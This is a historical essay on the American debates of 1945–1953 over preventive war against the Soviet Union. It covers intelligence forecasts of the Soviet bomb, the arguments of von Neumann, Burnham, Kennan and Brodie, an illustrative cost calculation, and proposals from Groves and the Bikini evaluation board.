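# Preventive War Debates During the American Atomic Monopoly, 1945–1953

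## Preventive war and the American atomic monopoly

The preventive war debates of 1945 to 1953 were arguments, mostly among Americans, over whether to attack the Soviet Union, or threaten to, before it could build a large atomic arsenal. Only the United States had atomic bombs from July 1945 to August 1949, a period historians call the atomic monopoly. For roughly four more years the Soviet Union had bombs but too few to do decisive harm to the United States. During that time a number of generals, a Secretary of the Navy, a handful of members of Congress and the British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should use its advantage while it lasted, some by war and others by the threat of it. They were always a small minority, according to RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study of first strikes for the US Air Force. Presidents Harry Truman and Dwight Eisenhower both rejected the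 idea.

### What counts as preventive war

A preventive war is one that a state starts, with no enemy attack under way or imminent, because it expects a later war to be worse. Usually the state sees the balance of strength moving against it, for example because its rival's economy is growing faster or the rival is about to get a new weapon. Germany in 1914 is a standard example. Its leaders thought a great European war was coming anyway and that Russia, which was industrialising quickly, would soon be too strong to beat, so fighting in 1914 looked better than fighting a few years later. RAND points out that they had overestimated Russia's growth, which is a reason for caution about any war proposed on the basis of a forecast.

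A preemptive attack is a first strike by a state that believes its enemy is about to attack or has already begun to. Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967, which opened the Six-Day War, is the usual example. Such attacks are rare, and RAND calls this one arguably the only unambiguous case in a century. People often confuse preemption with preventive war, and governments have a reason to blur the two, since "preemption" sounds more like self-defence. Washington and London called the 2003 invasion of Iraq preemptive, although Iraq did not appear poised to attack.

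The strategist Colin Gray (2007), in *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines*, distinguishes preemptive from preventive attack by whether the enemy has already decided on war. Before a preventive attack, the decision is still open, and the would-be attacker could instead wait, negotiate or build up its own forces. Gray informally calls the preventive option "shooting on suspicion". RAND interprets international law as accepting a truly preemptive attack as self-defence and usually rejecting a preventive one, though Gray thinks the United Nations Charter is loose enough to allow both.

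Preemption and preventive war also require different judgments. A government considering preemption can observe the rival's existing forces, and its main difficulty is judging whether they are about to attack. A government considering preventive war has to guess what forces the rival will build and what it will want years from now. RAND observes that leaders tend to infer a rival's future intentions from general theories about regimes and ideologies, since they have little other evidence. Americans considering preventive war in 1950 had to guess how many bombs Stalin would have in 1954 and what he would do with them.

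Ultimatums and deterrence both work by threat. An ultimatum is a demand with a deadline, backed by the threat of war if the other side refuses. Austria-Hungary sent one to Serbia in July 1914, allowed 48 hours for an answer, and declared war when the answer fell short. It is a form of coercion, which means getting a state to act, or to stop acting, by threatening harm instead of taking what one wants by force. Deterrence asks for less. The threat is to retaliate against an attack, and the other side can satisfy it by staying where it is. When Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe in July 1948, during the crisis over Berlin, he meant to signal that the United States would defend Western Europe with atomic weapons if necessary. (The aircraft lacked the modifications they needed to carry atomic bombs, as the historian David Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*,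 notes.)

A state that issues an ultimatum must fight or back down if the other side refuses. If it fights, it starts a war with no enemy attack in prospect. Anyone who seriously proposed an atomic ultimatum to Moscow was therefore proposing a preventive war that the Soviets could avoid by complying.

A strike on a rival's unfinished bomb plants is harder to classify under these definitions. The attacker destroys the plants before they have produced a weapon, but it does not invade and may want no further fighting. Israel did this in 1981 when its aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor. RAND describes the raid as a classic preventive attack but also lists it among the cases that are awkward to label, because the danger was years away while the opportunity to remove it was about to disappear. That urgency can feel like preemption to the people making the decision. Israel's motive was preventive,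 however, because its deadline came from its own closing window, meaning a period of advantage that its holder expects to lose, and not from any Iraqi attack in preparation.

Whether such a strike is a *war* is less clear. Gray distinguishes a preventive raid from a full preventive war and prefers the raid, but the attacker can't decide alone whether a raid leads to war. Iraq, already at war with Iran, did not respond by going to war with Israel. The Soviet Union of the late 1940s would have been more likely to fight back. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the American bomb, suggested that the United States should consider attacking Soviet research facilities if Moscow refused international control of atomic weapons. But by 1950, on Holloway's account, planners on both sides expected Soviet armies to respond to an American bombing campaign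 by driving the Western powers out of Europe. A raid on Soviet plants would probably have started a general war, so it makes sense to count proposals for one as proposals for preventive war.

### From Hiroshima to Eisenhower

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 and dropped two more, on Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. Stalin took the bombings as a move against the Soviet Union. On 20 August he signed a decree that put his security chief, Lavrenti Beria, in charge of a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb.

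For a while there was some hope of taking the bomb out of national control. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan at the United Nations to put atomic materials and plants under an international authority with powers of inspection. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that all countries destroy their bombs within three months, without inspections. The encyclopedia American Foreign Relations describes how the talks broke down. By May 1948 the UN commission was admitting that it could not reach agreement. In June the Soviet Union blockaded the land routes to West Berlin, and it kept them closed until May 1949.

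The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 without announcing it. The Americans learned of the test by detecting radioactivity in the air. On 9 September the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, gave Truman a carefully worded report of "abnormal radio-active contamination" over the northern Pacific, as William Burr of the National Security Archive recounts. Truman told the public two weeks later.

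Truman responded on 31 January 1950 by announcing that the United States would develop a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to set off a much larger one. He also ordered a review of national strategy. The resulting National Security Council paper, *NSC 68*, reached him in April and called for a rapid military build-up. The build-up looked unaffordable until North Korea invaded the South in June. China entered the Korean War late that year, and the American defence budget tripled between 1950 and 1953.

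On 1 November 1952 the United States exploded its first hydrogen device, "Mike", with a yield of ten megatons, about 700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Eisenhower became president in January 1953, Stalin died in March, and the two sides in Korea signed an armistice in July. In August the Soviet Union tested an intermediate type of hydrogen bomb.

### How long Americans thought they had

Advocates of preventive war needed to know when the Soviet Union would have its own atomic bomb, and American officials and scientists spent four years guessing. The historian Michael Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects their guesses, which ranged from two years to never.

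Groves, who knew more about building a bomb than anyone else, gave three different estimates in the autumn of 1945 of how long the Soviet Union would need to build one. In September he told the War Department it would take seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives it would take five to twenty years. In November he told the Senate it would take fifteen to twenty years if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy, "more likely the latter". Time's *World War III Preview*, an article on a 1946 book by atomic scientists, gave a longer estimate of twenty to sixty years.

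Most physicists who gave an estimate expected a Soviet bomb sooner. Many had known the leading Soviet physicists between the wars and thought them perfectly capable. Leo Szilard told Congress it might take six years. Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz said almost any industrial nation would need five. Irving Langmuir, a Nobel laureate who had visited the Soviet Union in 1945, thought the Russians might do it in three. One exception was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory, who wrote in a 1948 letter that the Soviets would not have a bomb "for a long time to come". Confronted with the letter at a hearing in 1954, he conceded that it had been "a bad guess".

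The CIA's forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb became less accurate over time. Donald Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) traces them from 1946, when the agency's analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953, through a series of refinements that each gave more weight to the later year. By July 1948, in the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), Hillenkoetter was telling Truman that mid-1950 was the earliest date "remotely possible" and mid-1953 the most probable. The agency repeated those dates in a report of 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test.

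| Forecaster | Date of forecast | First Soviet bomb expected | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groves, to the War Department | September 1945 | in 7 to 10 years | 3 to 6 years late |
| Szilard | October 1945 | in about 6 years | about 2 years late |
| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | in 15 to 20 years | 11 to 16 years late |
| Bethe and Seitz | 1946 | in about 5 years | about 2 years late |
| Langmuir | 1946 | perhaps in 3 years | about right |
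| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | by January 1951 | 16 months late |
| CIA, "most probable" date | July 1948 and August 1949 | mid-1953 | almost 4 years late |

According to *American Foreign Relations*, the Soviet test came fifteen years sooner than Washington expected. That is about right for Groves's Senate testimony but badly wrong for the CIA's estimates. The Interim Committee, a wartime advisory group, had made a fairly good estimate in June 1945, before the first atomic test. The Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that the committee put the American lead in production plants at three to ten years, a wide range that included the right answer.

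Oddly, the people with the most secret information did worst at predicting when the Soviet Union would get the bomb. Gordin's explanation starts with uranium. Groves knew, and most of the physicists did not, that a secret Anglo-American trust had cornered 97 percent of the world's known supply. He also thought little of Soviet engineers and knew what it took to build an entire industry from scratch. His reasoning was sensible, since the uranium shortage and the ruined economy were what slowed the Soviet project. But he did not account for Stalin's ability to strip factories from Eastern Europe and starve the civilian economy to pay for a bomb without worrying about unrest. Groves also seems to have given no weight to Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, although he knew more about it than anyone.

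The CIA's analysts also trusted geological estimates that the Soviet Union had little uranium, and they had less excuse because they had evidence to the contrary. From late 1946 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making very pure calcium for shipment to the Soviet Union. By January it was making 30 tons a month, when the United States made three to five tons a year. The only use for so much calcium of that purity was in making uranium metal, and the shipments were enough to produce as much as 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts worked this out and even inferred that the Soviets were building two large plutonium reactors. But they estimated that Soviet uranium reserves were too small for such a project, so they concluded that it must be going badly. In fact Soviet miners were already digging usable ore in the Urals. The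 analysts judged that, even in what they considered the worst case, the Soviets could not have a first bomb before January 1950, which was four months after they actually tested one.

Another problem, in Gordin's view, was that few forecasters defined "having the bomb," which could mean a working reactor, a first test, a sizeable stockpile or the aircraft to deliver it. People who said in 1945 that it would take five years were still saying five years in 1947 and 1949.

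These errors made the question of preventive war seem less urgent. A president could leave it to his successors if he relied on Groves's longest estimate, or wait until about 1952 if he relied on the CIA's. The chance to attack a Soviet Union without atomic bombs passed before most of the government thought it was time to decide.

### Why the argument outlived the monopoly

Calls for preventive war grew louder after the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, even though the test had ended the monopoly their advocates wanted to exploit. RAND finds no sign that these calls increased in the immediate aftermath of the test. They returned in strength with the Korean War in the summer of 1950, when American officials believed Moscow was behind the North Korean invasion.

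Korea explains the timing, but not why attacking a country that now had atomic bombs should have seemed any more sensible than attacking one that had none. The explanation lies in the size of the Soviet stockpile. The Soviet Union used up its first bomb in the test, and had enough plutonium for a second only on 1 November 1949 and for a third on 28 December. With two or three bombs and doubtful means of delivering them, it had broken the American monopoly but had not removed the American advantage. American planners feared the moment when the Soviet stockpile would be large enough to cripple the United States, which was still some years off.

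In 1950 the CIA's *Estimate of the Effects of the Soviet Possession of the Atomic Bomb* put the Soviet stockpile at 10 to 20 bombs in the middle of that year and about 100 some time during 1953. On what it called "even less certain grounds", the agency expected the stockpile to reach 200 between mid-1954 and the end of 1955. Two years earlier it had told Truman that the Soviets would have at most 50 bombs in 1955, and no more than 20 if they took until 1953 to build the first. The first Soviet test, which ended the American monopoly earlier than expected, also led the CIA to multiply its forecast for the mid-1950s by at least four.

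The American military services had worked out what such numbers would do, counting only bombs that actually reached their targets:

- With 10 to 50 bombs on target, the Soviet Union could destroy the headquarters of the federal government, cause more than a million casualties, and delay or weaken the American atomic counterattack.
- With 50 to 125, it could prevent the United States from launching that counterattack immediately.
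- With up to 200, it could cause more than ten million casualties, cut industrial capacity by as much as 30 to 50 percent, and perhaps knock the United States out of the war.

The National Security Council's NSC 68 used nearly the same stockpile figures and assumed for planning purposes that 40 to 60 percent of the bombs the Soviets sent would arrive. It therefore set the "critical date" at the point when the Soviets would have 200 bombs, enough to put about 100 on American targets, and it placed that date in mid-1954. The CIA's own table gave a range of 120 to 200 bombs for that time, and NSC 68 kept only the top figure. The year 1954 thus became a fixed point in American thinking on the basis of rather weak arithmetic. At the same delivery rates, the Soviet Union would have needed about 330 to 500 bombs to land the 200 in the services' worst case, more than anyone was predicting for 1955.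 The 100 bombs of 1953 would have meant 40 to 60 on target, which would have been dreadful but not a defeat.

The CIA admitted that nobody had yet made a realistic estimate of Soviet ability to deliver bombs against American defences. The Soviet bomber was a copy of the B-29, and its crews might have to fly one-way missions. The agency also saw no firm basis for assuming that Moscow intended a war with the United States, and thought Soviet leaders preferred to spread communism by revolution. The intelligence organisations of the State Department, Army, Navy and Air Force dissented from the CIA's paper and also disagreed with one another.

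But the date mattered even to people who doubted that Stalin wanted war. NSC 68 argued that once the Kremlin believed it could wipe out American atomic superiority in a surprise attack, it might be tempted to try. Two large arsenals could then act "not as a deterrent, but as an incitement to war". If so, the most dangerous years were still to come, and the American advantage would be shrinking as they arrived. NSC 68 proposed to push the date back by rearming, but the same reasoning could support attacking before it arrived. In 1950, advocates of preventive war also had an official year-by-year table of Soviet strength, which nobody had in 1946. According to that table, the Soviet Union had 10 to 20 atomic bombs when the Korean War began.

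## The argument for attacking before the Soviet Union was armed

An American who wanted to attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s had to believe five things:

1. The Soviet Union will get atomic weapons.
2. Once armed, it will probably attack the West, or dominate it by threatening to.
3. The United States can win a war now at a bearable cost.
4. Nothing short of war will prevent the danger.
5. It is permissible to start such a war.

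Advocates usually argued hard for one or two of these premises and treated the rest as obvious. Some air power theorists started from the belief that America could win, and thought bombing worked best for the side that struck first. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) quotes a general as saying, "If you want to prevent getting hit, hit." Bertrand Russell doubted that war itself was necessary, because he hoped the threat of it would be enough. The mathematician John von Neumann and the philosopher James Burnham cared most about what the Soviet Union would do once it was armed.

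### Von Neumann's "why not today?"

Von Neumann was a Hungarian-born professor at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. He had worked on the atomic bomb during the war, helped found game theory, and advised the armed services on weapons. People now associate him with preventive war mainly because of one remark: "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" He added that if you said five o'clock today, he would ask why not one o'clock.

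The remark comes from an obituary in Life magazine, *Passing of a Great Mind*, in which Blair (1957) wrote that von Neumann had been saying this in 1950. Blair does not say who heard it, on what occasion, or how he learned of it. Later writers have made the remark look better attested than it is. *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a short review in American Heritage of a book about von Neumann, says that Life quoted him in 1950, which would mean that he saw his words in print and had seven years to deny them. Life printed them only after he died.

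The exact words rest on one journalist's report, which names no witness. Von Neumann's support for preventive war is more certain, although the evidence for it comes from the same article. Blair had talked to von Neumann's widow and friends, plainly admired him, and had no obvious reason to make him sound bloodthirsty. He reports that after the defeat of Germany and Japan, von Neumann urged the United States to build more powerful atomic weapons at once and use them before the Soviets had any. Blair also calls him one of the few scientists to advocate preventive war.

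According to Blair, von Neumann thought the world had become too small for nations to run their affairs independently, so a world government was bound to come. He thought it could not come while Soviet communism ruled half the globe, and that a clash with the Russians was therefore "not a question of whether but when".

Von Neumann's joke about one o'clock follows once someone accepts that war is a question of "when". If war is certain and the enemy gets stronger every day, the best day to attack is the first one available. But this argument assumes that war is certain without giving a reason to think so. Someone who thinks war is only fairly likely has to weigh the chance that it never happens against the danger of fighting a stronger enemy later. Von Neumann's own deadline had also passed by 1950, so his case then depended on the Soviet arsenal still being small.

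### Burnham's argument for a monopoly

James Burnham supplied the argument missing from von Neumann's remark. Sempa (2000) describes him as a leading American Trotskyist of the 1930s who worked for the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency, and then became one of the main critics of containment. In *The Struggle for the World* (1947), Burnham argued that civilisation could survive atomic weapons only if a single power controlled all of them.

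Burnham argued that if two powers have atomic bombs, the leaders of each know that the other could destroy them very quickly and may just have invented something worse. They can't rely on the other side's goodwill, especially when the other side has the same reasons to fear them. Each therefore concludes that it had better strike first, by surprise, and hope to survive the retaliation, and sooner or later one of them does. Hansen (1947), a Trotskyist who reviewed Burnham's book, summarises the expected result as the annihilation of one of the powers and probably both. Burnham even saw "a definite material possibility of the total annihilation of human life".

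Burnham then asked who should hold the monopoly. He argued that abolishing the bomb would not work, because the science and industry that had produced it would produce it again. A United Nations commission would not work either, because it would only be a committee of sovereign states. He thought a true world government would solve the problem, and said he shared the ideal, but he found almost no case in history of separate states uniting by free choice, and even the apparent exceptions had needed a shared culture and an outside enemy. He did not expect the whole world to unite in the few years available. Only the United States and the Soviet Union had the industry, scientists and population to hold a monopoly, so he concluded that it had to be one of them.

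Burnham proposed a political offensive backed by the bomb, not an immediate attack. He wanted the United States to unite with Britain, push Western Europe into a federation, reward friends and refuse all help to enemies, and aim propaganda at the Soviet population. He called the result an American empire, and later in the book "democratic world order". He preferred that the Soviet regime fall from within, and he thought a confident American policy was more likely to frighten Moscow into concessions than to provoke it.

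Burnham expected the Soviets to have atomic weapons within about five years, and he thought that agreements to control them were worthless and that two atomic powers could not live side by side. These views left an attack as the only option if political pressure did not break the Soviet government in time. Burnham came close to accepting this conclusion, writing that the United States had less to fear from an early war than from a later one in which the Soviets had atomic weapons from the start.

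He also held that the Third World War had already started, in the spring of 1944. This helped his argument, because an atomic attack would then be a new phase of an existing war, and nobody would have to ask whether starting one was permissible. He still held this view in *The Coming Defeat of Communism* (1950), though Time's *The War Without a Name* makes clear that he meant a war without massed armies.

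Reviewers disliked how few choices Burnham offered. The Spectator's *Marxism and the Atom* (1948) advised suspicion of all "only alternatives" in such a complex matter. Commentary's *The Communist Conspiracy* was harsher, saying he had a knack for moving by strict logic from almost correct premises to "conclusions which are largely wrong". That criticism is fair, because although Burnham admitted that war was not inevitable, he treated something improbable as impossible at each step, and by the end he had ruled out every option except American or Soviet supremacy.

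### Would an armed Soviet Union have attacked?

The advocates were right that the Soviet Union would get the bomb. Burnham, who had no access to secret estimates, predicted the date much more accurately than the CIA did. After August 1949 nobody could dispute the point, and the argument depended on what Soviet leaders would do with a large arsenal.

George Kennan, the diplomat who devised containment, thought advocates of preventive war had misread Soviet leaders. He served in the American embassy in Moscow from 1944 to 1946, and in February 1946 he sent Washington the analysis now known as the Long Telegram. The historian Wright, in *Mr. "X" and Containment*, finds the policy's basic premise in this telegram. Kennan wrote that Soviet power, unlike Nazi Germany, did not follow fixed plans and "does not take unnecessary risks". It usually withdrew when it met strong resistance, so he concluded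 that the United States could deal with it without a general war.

Events in Iran soon seemed to support his view. Soviet troops stayed there after 2 March 1946, the agreed date for their departure. The United States protested and sent a battleship to the eastern Mediterranean. By 25 March Moscow had agreed to withdraw them.

Kennan wrote the State Department's *Résumé of World Situation* for Secretary of State George Marshall in November 1947. His first point was that many people had "vastly exaggerated" the danger of war. He wrote that the Soviet government neither wanted nor expected a war with the United States in the foreseeable future. When Marshall read a version of the paper to the cabinet, he dropped "vastly", added "I think", and moved the point about exaggerated danger from first place to last.

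Kennan explained his view most fully in *The Soviet Union and the Atlantic Pact* (1952), a dispatch he sent to the State Department as ambassador in Moscow. He argued that Soviet leaders came out of the Second World War hoping to avoid another for fifteen or twenty years. The fighting had exhausted the country and set back its industrial growth by about a decade. A modern transport system alone would take ten to fifteen years to build. Soviet leaders also had to train new officials and create new police forces and armies in Eastern Europe.

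Soviet leaders also thought they could win without a general war. Their doctrine was that capitalism was decaying from within and that an open contest with a stronger enemy was foolish. Lenin had recommended a "state of partial war", fought by subversion, propaganda and playing the capitalist countries off against one another. In 1945 the prospects for this looked excellent. Kennan thought the Kremlin could reasonably hope to dominate Western Europe within three to five years without sending the Red Army any further.

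The dispatch also covers the two things that alarmed Americans most. The Soviet Union kept an enormous army after 1945, but Russian governments had usually done so, partly because they felt insecure at home and partly because soldiers were cheap. Kennan saw no evidence that the invasion in Korea belonged to any global plan. He thought Moscow had launched it mainly in response to American plans to keep forces in Japan, and had regarded it as a civil war in a third country, which it considered permissible.

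Burnham would have agreed with much of this. He too thought the communists would prefer to put off a general war, by his estimate for ten or fifteen years, and that they were counting on capitalism to collapse. But he thought they wanted the time partly to overcome their weaknesses, including their lack of atomic bombs. The real disagreement was over this motive, and Soviet behaviour in the 1940s could not settle it, because a rival would be cautious whether it expected to win peacefully or intended to attack when it was ready.

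Wright stresses that Kennan's confidence in Soviet restraint rested on American military superiority, above all in the air and at sea. One reason Kennan gave for that restraint was the Soviet belief that communism was still weaker than its enemies. An advocate of preventive war could answer that this reason would disappear once the Soviets had a few hundred bombs. Kennan did not firmly deny this. He wrote that Soviet leaders had never ruled out violence, that Western weakness might tempt them, and that a drastic change in the course of the Cold War could change their minds.

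Other officials who shared his general view also made arguments that could support the opposite conclusion. Early in 1951 Joyce, a member of the State Department's planning staff, circulated a speech by a man named Stevens, who did not believe the Soviets would choose open war "until all other means of achieving the ultimate goal" had failed. Joyce understood that the speech had caused a stir in the Air Force. Stevens was arguing against expecting war, but an airman could have used the same sentence to argue that war would come in the end.

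Soviet weakness was only one of Kennan's reasons for doubting that Moscow would start a war. A Soviet leader who believed that history was on his side would still believe it with a hundred bombs, and he would still have to hold down Eastern Europe. The advocates of attacking first had a weaker case. They had no Soviet war plan and no intelligence of one, and the CIA's 1950 estimate did not support them on this point. They reasoned mostly from communist ideology, which Kennan knew better and read differently. Leffler, in *Remembering George Kennan*, checks Kennan's early papers against documents from the Soviet archives and finds "both brilliant insights and glaring omissions". But Kennan's account is much better supported for the years around 1950, when the United States would have had to decide, though both sides were guessing about 1955 and after.

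### Could anything short of war have worked?

Kennan never denied that Moscow wanted to dominate Europe. He thought the United States could prevent this by means other than war, and by November 1947 he believed the Americans had largely done so, at least for the moment. He credited this partly to the prospect of American economic aid and partly to the American refusal to withdraw troops from former enemy countries before a satisfactory peace settlement. He advised restoring a balance of power in Europe and Asia by strengthening local resistance to communism. He also wanted the Europeans to carry more of the burden, because he thought the United States lacked the resources to carry it alone in the long run.

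He did think war could start in two ways. Moscow might lose control of its followers in the Balkans and be drawn into a war by them. Or Soviet rule in Eastern Europe might start to collapse, and a frightened Kremlin might then "resort to desperate measures". In both cases the Soviet Union would go to war because it was losing control, whereas the advocates expected it to attack because it was growing stronger. Burnham's plan to win the satellites away would have increased the second danger.

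Containment dealt with political pressure. Deterrence was the alternative to preventive war for dealing with an atomic attack, and its first important theorist was Bernard Brodie, a naval specialist at Yale who turned from studying sea power to studying the bomb within days of Hiroshima. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb* quotes his 1946 essay, which said that the military's chief purpose had until then been to win wars, and that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them." If a country can absorb an atomic attack and still destroy the attacker's cities, the attacker has nothing to gain by striking, however many bombs it has.

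Burnham thought it foolish to expect fear to prevent war. He believed that fear starts wars, and that most modern wars had been preventive in the minds of the people who fought them. In his view, two centres of atomic power would be like a grenade with the pin pulled. He and Brodie both assumed that leaders would be afraid, but disagreed about what frightened leaders would do. The leader Burnham imagined expects severe retaliation but hopes, with luck, to survive it. That hope makes sense only if a surprise attack can destroy most of the other side's bombs or the aircraft that carry them.

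In the early 1950s, the possibility that a surprise attack could destroy American bombers was a serious worry, as NSC 68 shows. But a country can disperse and protect its bombers and watch for an attack at far less cost than fighting a war. Burnham recognized that deterrence requires bombers that can survive a first strike, but he did not show that the United States would be unable to protect enough of them.

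Brodie returned to preventive war in *Strategy in the Missile Age* (1959), and he took it more seriously than most of its opponents did. He accepted the advocates' premise that as long as war is possible, its outcome matters, and some outcomes would be much worse than others. He also saw a drawback to refusing to strike first. In a passage quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2018), he wrote that by rejecting preventive war Americans had committed themselves "completely and inevitably" to deterrence, which then had to keep working indefinitely. He even conceded part of Burnham's point about fear, warning that a country can frighten its rival too much, especially if it seems too ready to attack.

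But Brodie rejected the conclusion. His main objection in the book, excerpted in Arms Control Wonk's *Brodie Wonkathon* (2012), was that it was "somewhat bizarre" to choose a terrible course now mostly because "we or our heirs would be too stupid" to handle the problem later. The heirs would have a harder problem, as an advocate could reply, because the atomic monopoly would be gone for good, but they would also have years to work on it, whereas an attack would leave them with the consequences of an atomic war.

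Brodie's verdict may not fully apply to the years of the American monopoly, because he wrote it in the age of hydrogen bombs and missiles. He argued that a total nuclear war might destroy even the values, such as personal freedom, that could seem worth fighting it for. That argument was weaker in 1948, when only the United States had atomic bombs. His point about the heirs applies equally well to both periods.

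The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a general war. That counts heavily against Burnham, who thought in 1947 that full-scale war might hold off for four or five years and, "much more improbably", for ten. If the chance of war was really nine in ten, peace had only a one-in-ten chance. The absence of war counts much less against an advocate who put the chance at three in ten, because that estimate made peace more likely than war.

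### A calculation with invented numbers

An attack could make sense even if a later war was unlikely, provided that the later war would be bad enough and the attack was sure to prevent it. A calculation shows how much the argument depends on that last condition. Let C_now be the harm from attacking now and C_later the harm from a later war against an armed Soviet Union. Let p be the chance of the later war if the United States waits, q the chance that an attack disarms the Soviet Union, and p′ the chance of a later war if the attack fails to do so.

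Waiting then has an expected cost of p × C_later. Attacking costs C_now for certain. If the attack fails to disarm the Soviet Union, there may be a later war as well, which adds (1 − q) × p′ × C_later. Attacking is therefore better only if

C_now < [p − (1 − q)p′] × C_later

Using invented numbers and arbitrary units, let C_now = 10, C_later = 100, p = 0.3 and p′ = 0.5. The chance of a later war is higher after a failed attack (p′) because the Soviet Union would presumably want revenge and expect another attack.

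| Chance that the attack disarms the Soviet Union (q) | Right side of the inequality | Expected cost of attacking | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 30 | Attack |
| 0.6 | 10 | 30 | 30 | Neither |
| 0.5 | 5 | 35 | 30 | Wait |

If an attack is certain to disarm the Soviet Union, the United States should accept losses of up to 30 to avoid the later war, so an attack with losses of 10 is well worth making. If the attack has only an even chance of success, the limit falls to 5 and the attack is a mistake, even though Soviet intentions are the same in both cases. The attack breaks even at a 60 percent chance of success. How close the United States could have come to that depends on its bombs, its bombers and its knowledge of the targets.

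The estimate of Soviet intentions matters just as much, because two people who agree about what American bombers could do can still reach opposite conclusions about attacking. If someone thinks, roughly as Burnham did, that a later war is 90 percent likely whether or not a failed attack comes first, then even an attack with a one-in-eight chance of success is worth making. Someone closer to Kennan might put the chance of a later war at 5 percent. The expected loss from waiting is then 5, and since the attack itself brings a loss of 10, it is not worth making even if it is certain to succeed.

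The sum leaves out Soviet domination without war, which the advocates feared almost as much as war itself. Including it would strengthen their case. But q has to mean disarming the Soviet Union for good, and Burnham had explained why destroying atomic plants achieves nothing lasting while the science and industry behind them survive. To keep a defeated Soviet Union disarmed, the United States would have had to occupy it, install a friendly government or bomb it again every few years, and C_now would have to include that cost.

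The formula also leaves out what a government can do while it waits. It can build up its defences, strengthen its allies and reconsider the next year, all of which can lower p, whereas preparing to attack may raise it. Kennan observed in 1952 that governments that believe war is coming act in ways that make it more likely. He thought American newspapers had helped persuade Soviet leaders that the West was planning to attack them by printing maps of Soviet cities within bomber range and debating whether to use the bomb as a threat.

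The result also depends on whose losses are counted. An American planner might include only American casualties in C_now, but the bombs would have fallen on Soviet civilians, and the Red Army would have advanced on Western Europe. Counting everyone's losses could easily raise C_now from 10 to 25, and the attack would then need a 90 percent chance of success. Some people would say that a government may not start such a war even if the calculation favours attacking, and changing the numbers would not answer that objection.

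Finally, attacking would cause certain and immediate harm, while the harm from waiting could only be guessed at because the war might never happen. Brodie thought a president would need an "almost boundless" degree of conviction to give the order, and a probability of 0.3 seems too low to give anyone that much.

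## Proposals to attack first inside the armed forces and the cabinet

Von Neumann and Burnham could only give advice, but between 1946 and 1953 several officers and officials who might have had to plan or carry out an attack on the Soviet Union made related proposals inside the government. Two of them spoke publicly in the late summer of 1950. Most avoided the phrase "preventive war" and argued that atomic weapons required a new definition of aggression, under which an American first strike would count as self-defence.

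### Groves's memorandum

In a memorandum of 2 January 1946 on what atomic weapons meant for the future army, Groves wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would not let any foreign power make or possess atomic weapons unless that power was a firm ally in which Americans had absolute confidence. If any other country started to make them, "we would destroy its capacity to make them" before it had got far enough to be a threat. The memorandum is the first document in *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy*, a collection of official documents published by the State Department.

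In the memorandum, Groves was describing what a realistic country would do, and he plainly thought the United States was not one. He also named an alternative, an enforceable world agreement to outlaw atomic weapons. He was therefore proposing a rule for the future, not asking for orders. He could treat it that way because he expected the Soviets to need fifteen or twenty years to build a bomb, as he had told the Senate in November.

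By his own rule, the time to attack had already come, because the Soviet Union was not a firm ally and had begun its crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. But the rule could work only if the American government noticed when such a programme started, and it did not learn that the Soviets had succeeded until it detected radioactivity from their first test.

The administration first tried the alternative, Baruch's plan for international control. Most of the documents that follow Groves's memorandum in the collection concern Britain, which wanted a share of atomic materials and information. Washington haggled over this even though Britain was one of its closest allies.

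### The Bikini board and its new definition of aggression

In July 1946 the United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll, mainly to test their effects on warships. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had a board evaluate the tests. Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chaired the board, and most of its other members and advisers were generals and admirals. One member was Lieutenant General Albert Wedemeyer, the Army's director of plans. In January 1947 he warned an audience at the National War College that the Soviets would have atomic weapons within a few years and could then defeat the United States by surprise.

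The board delivered its final report in December 1947, and it covered much more than ships. Gentile quotes its warning that atomic bombs, used together with biological and chemical weapons, could "depopulate vast areas of the earth's surface". Because an enemy with such weapons could strike without notice, the board wanted Americans to revise their "traditional attitudes toward what constitutes acts of aggression". It held that offensive measures would be the only generally effective defence, and that the United States must be ready to use them before a "potential enemy" could do it significant damage.

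The Joint Chiefs did not argue against the change and agreed that the president should consider it. They bracketed the relevant paragraphs in the report they sent to the White House so that Truman would not miss them, and wrote in a covering letter that such a decision was political and belonged to him.

Secretary of Defense James Forrestal attached his own letter, explaining that the bracketed passages concerned new legislation. Congress would redefine aggression and "incipient attack", and the president would have a duty, after consulting the Cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent or hinder an atomic attack on the United States.

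Retaliating against an attack that hasn't happened yet is an odd idea. Gentile thinks Forrestal chose the word as a hedge, and that it implied the country was already at war. A milder reading is that the president would only be acting preemptively. An attack is certainly incipient when Soviet crews are loading bombs onto their aircraft, and striking at that moment needs no great revision of anyone's attitudes. But Forrestal's wording also covers a wider meaning, in which an attack is incipient once the Soviets have a working bomb plant, and the same statute would then oblige the president to start a preventive war. The board seems to have wanted the wider meaning, since it wrote of a "potential enemy", which is just an armed rival.

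Congress never passed such a law, and Truman never asked for one.

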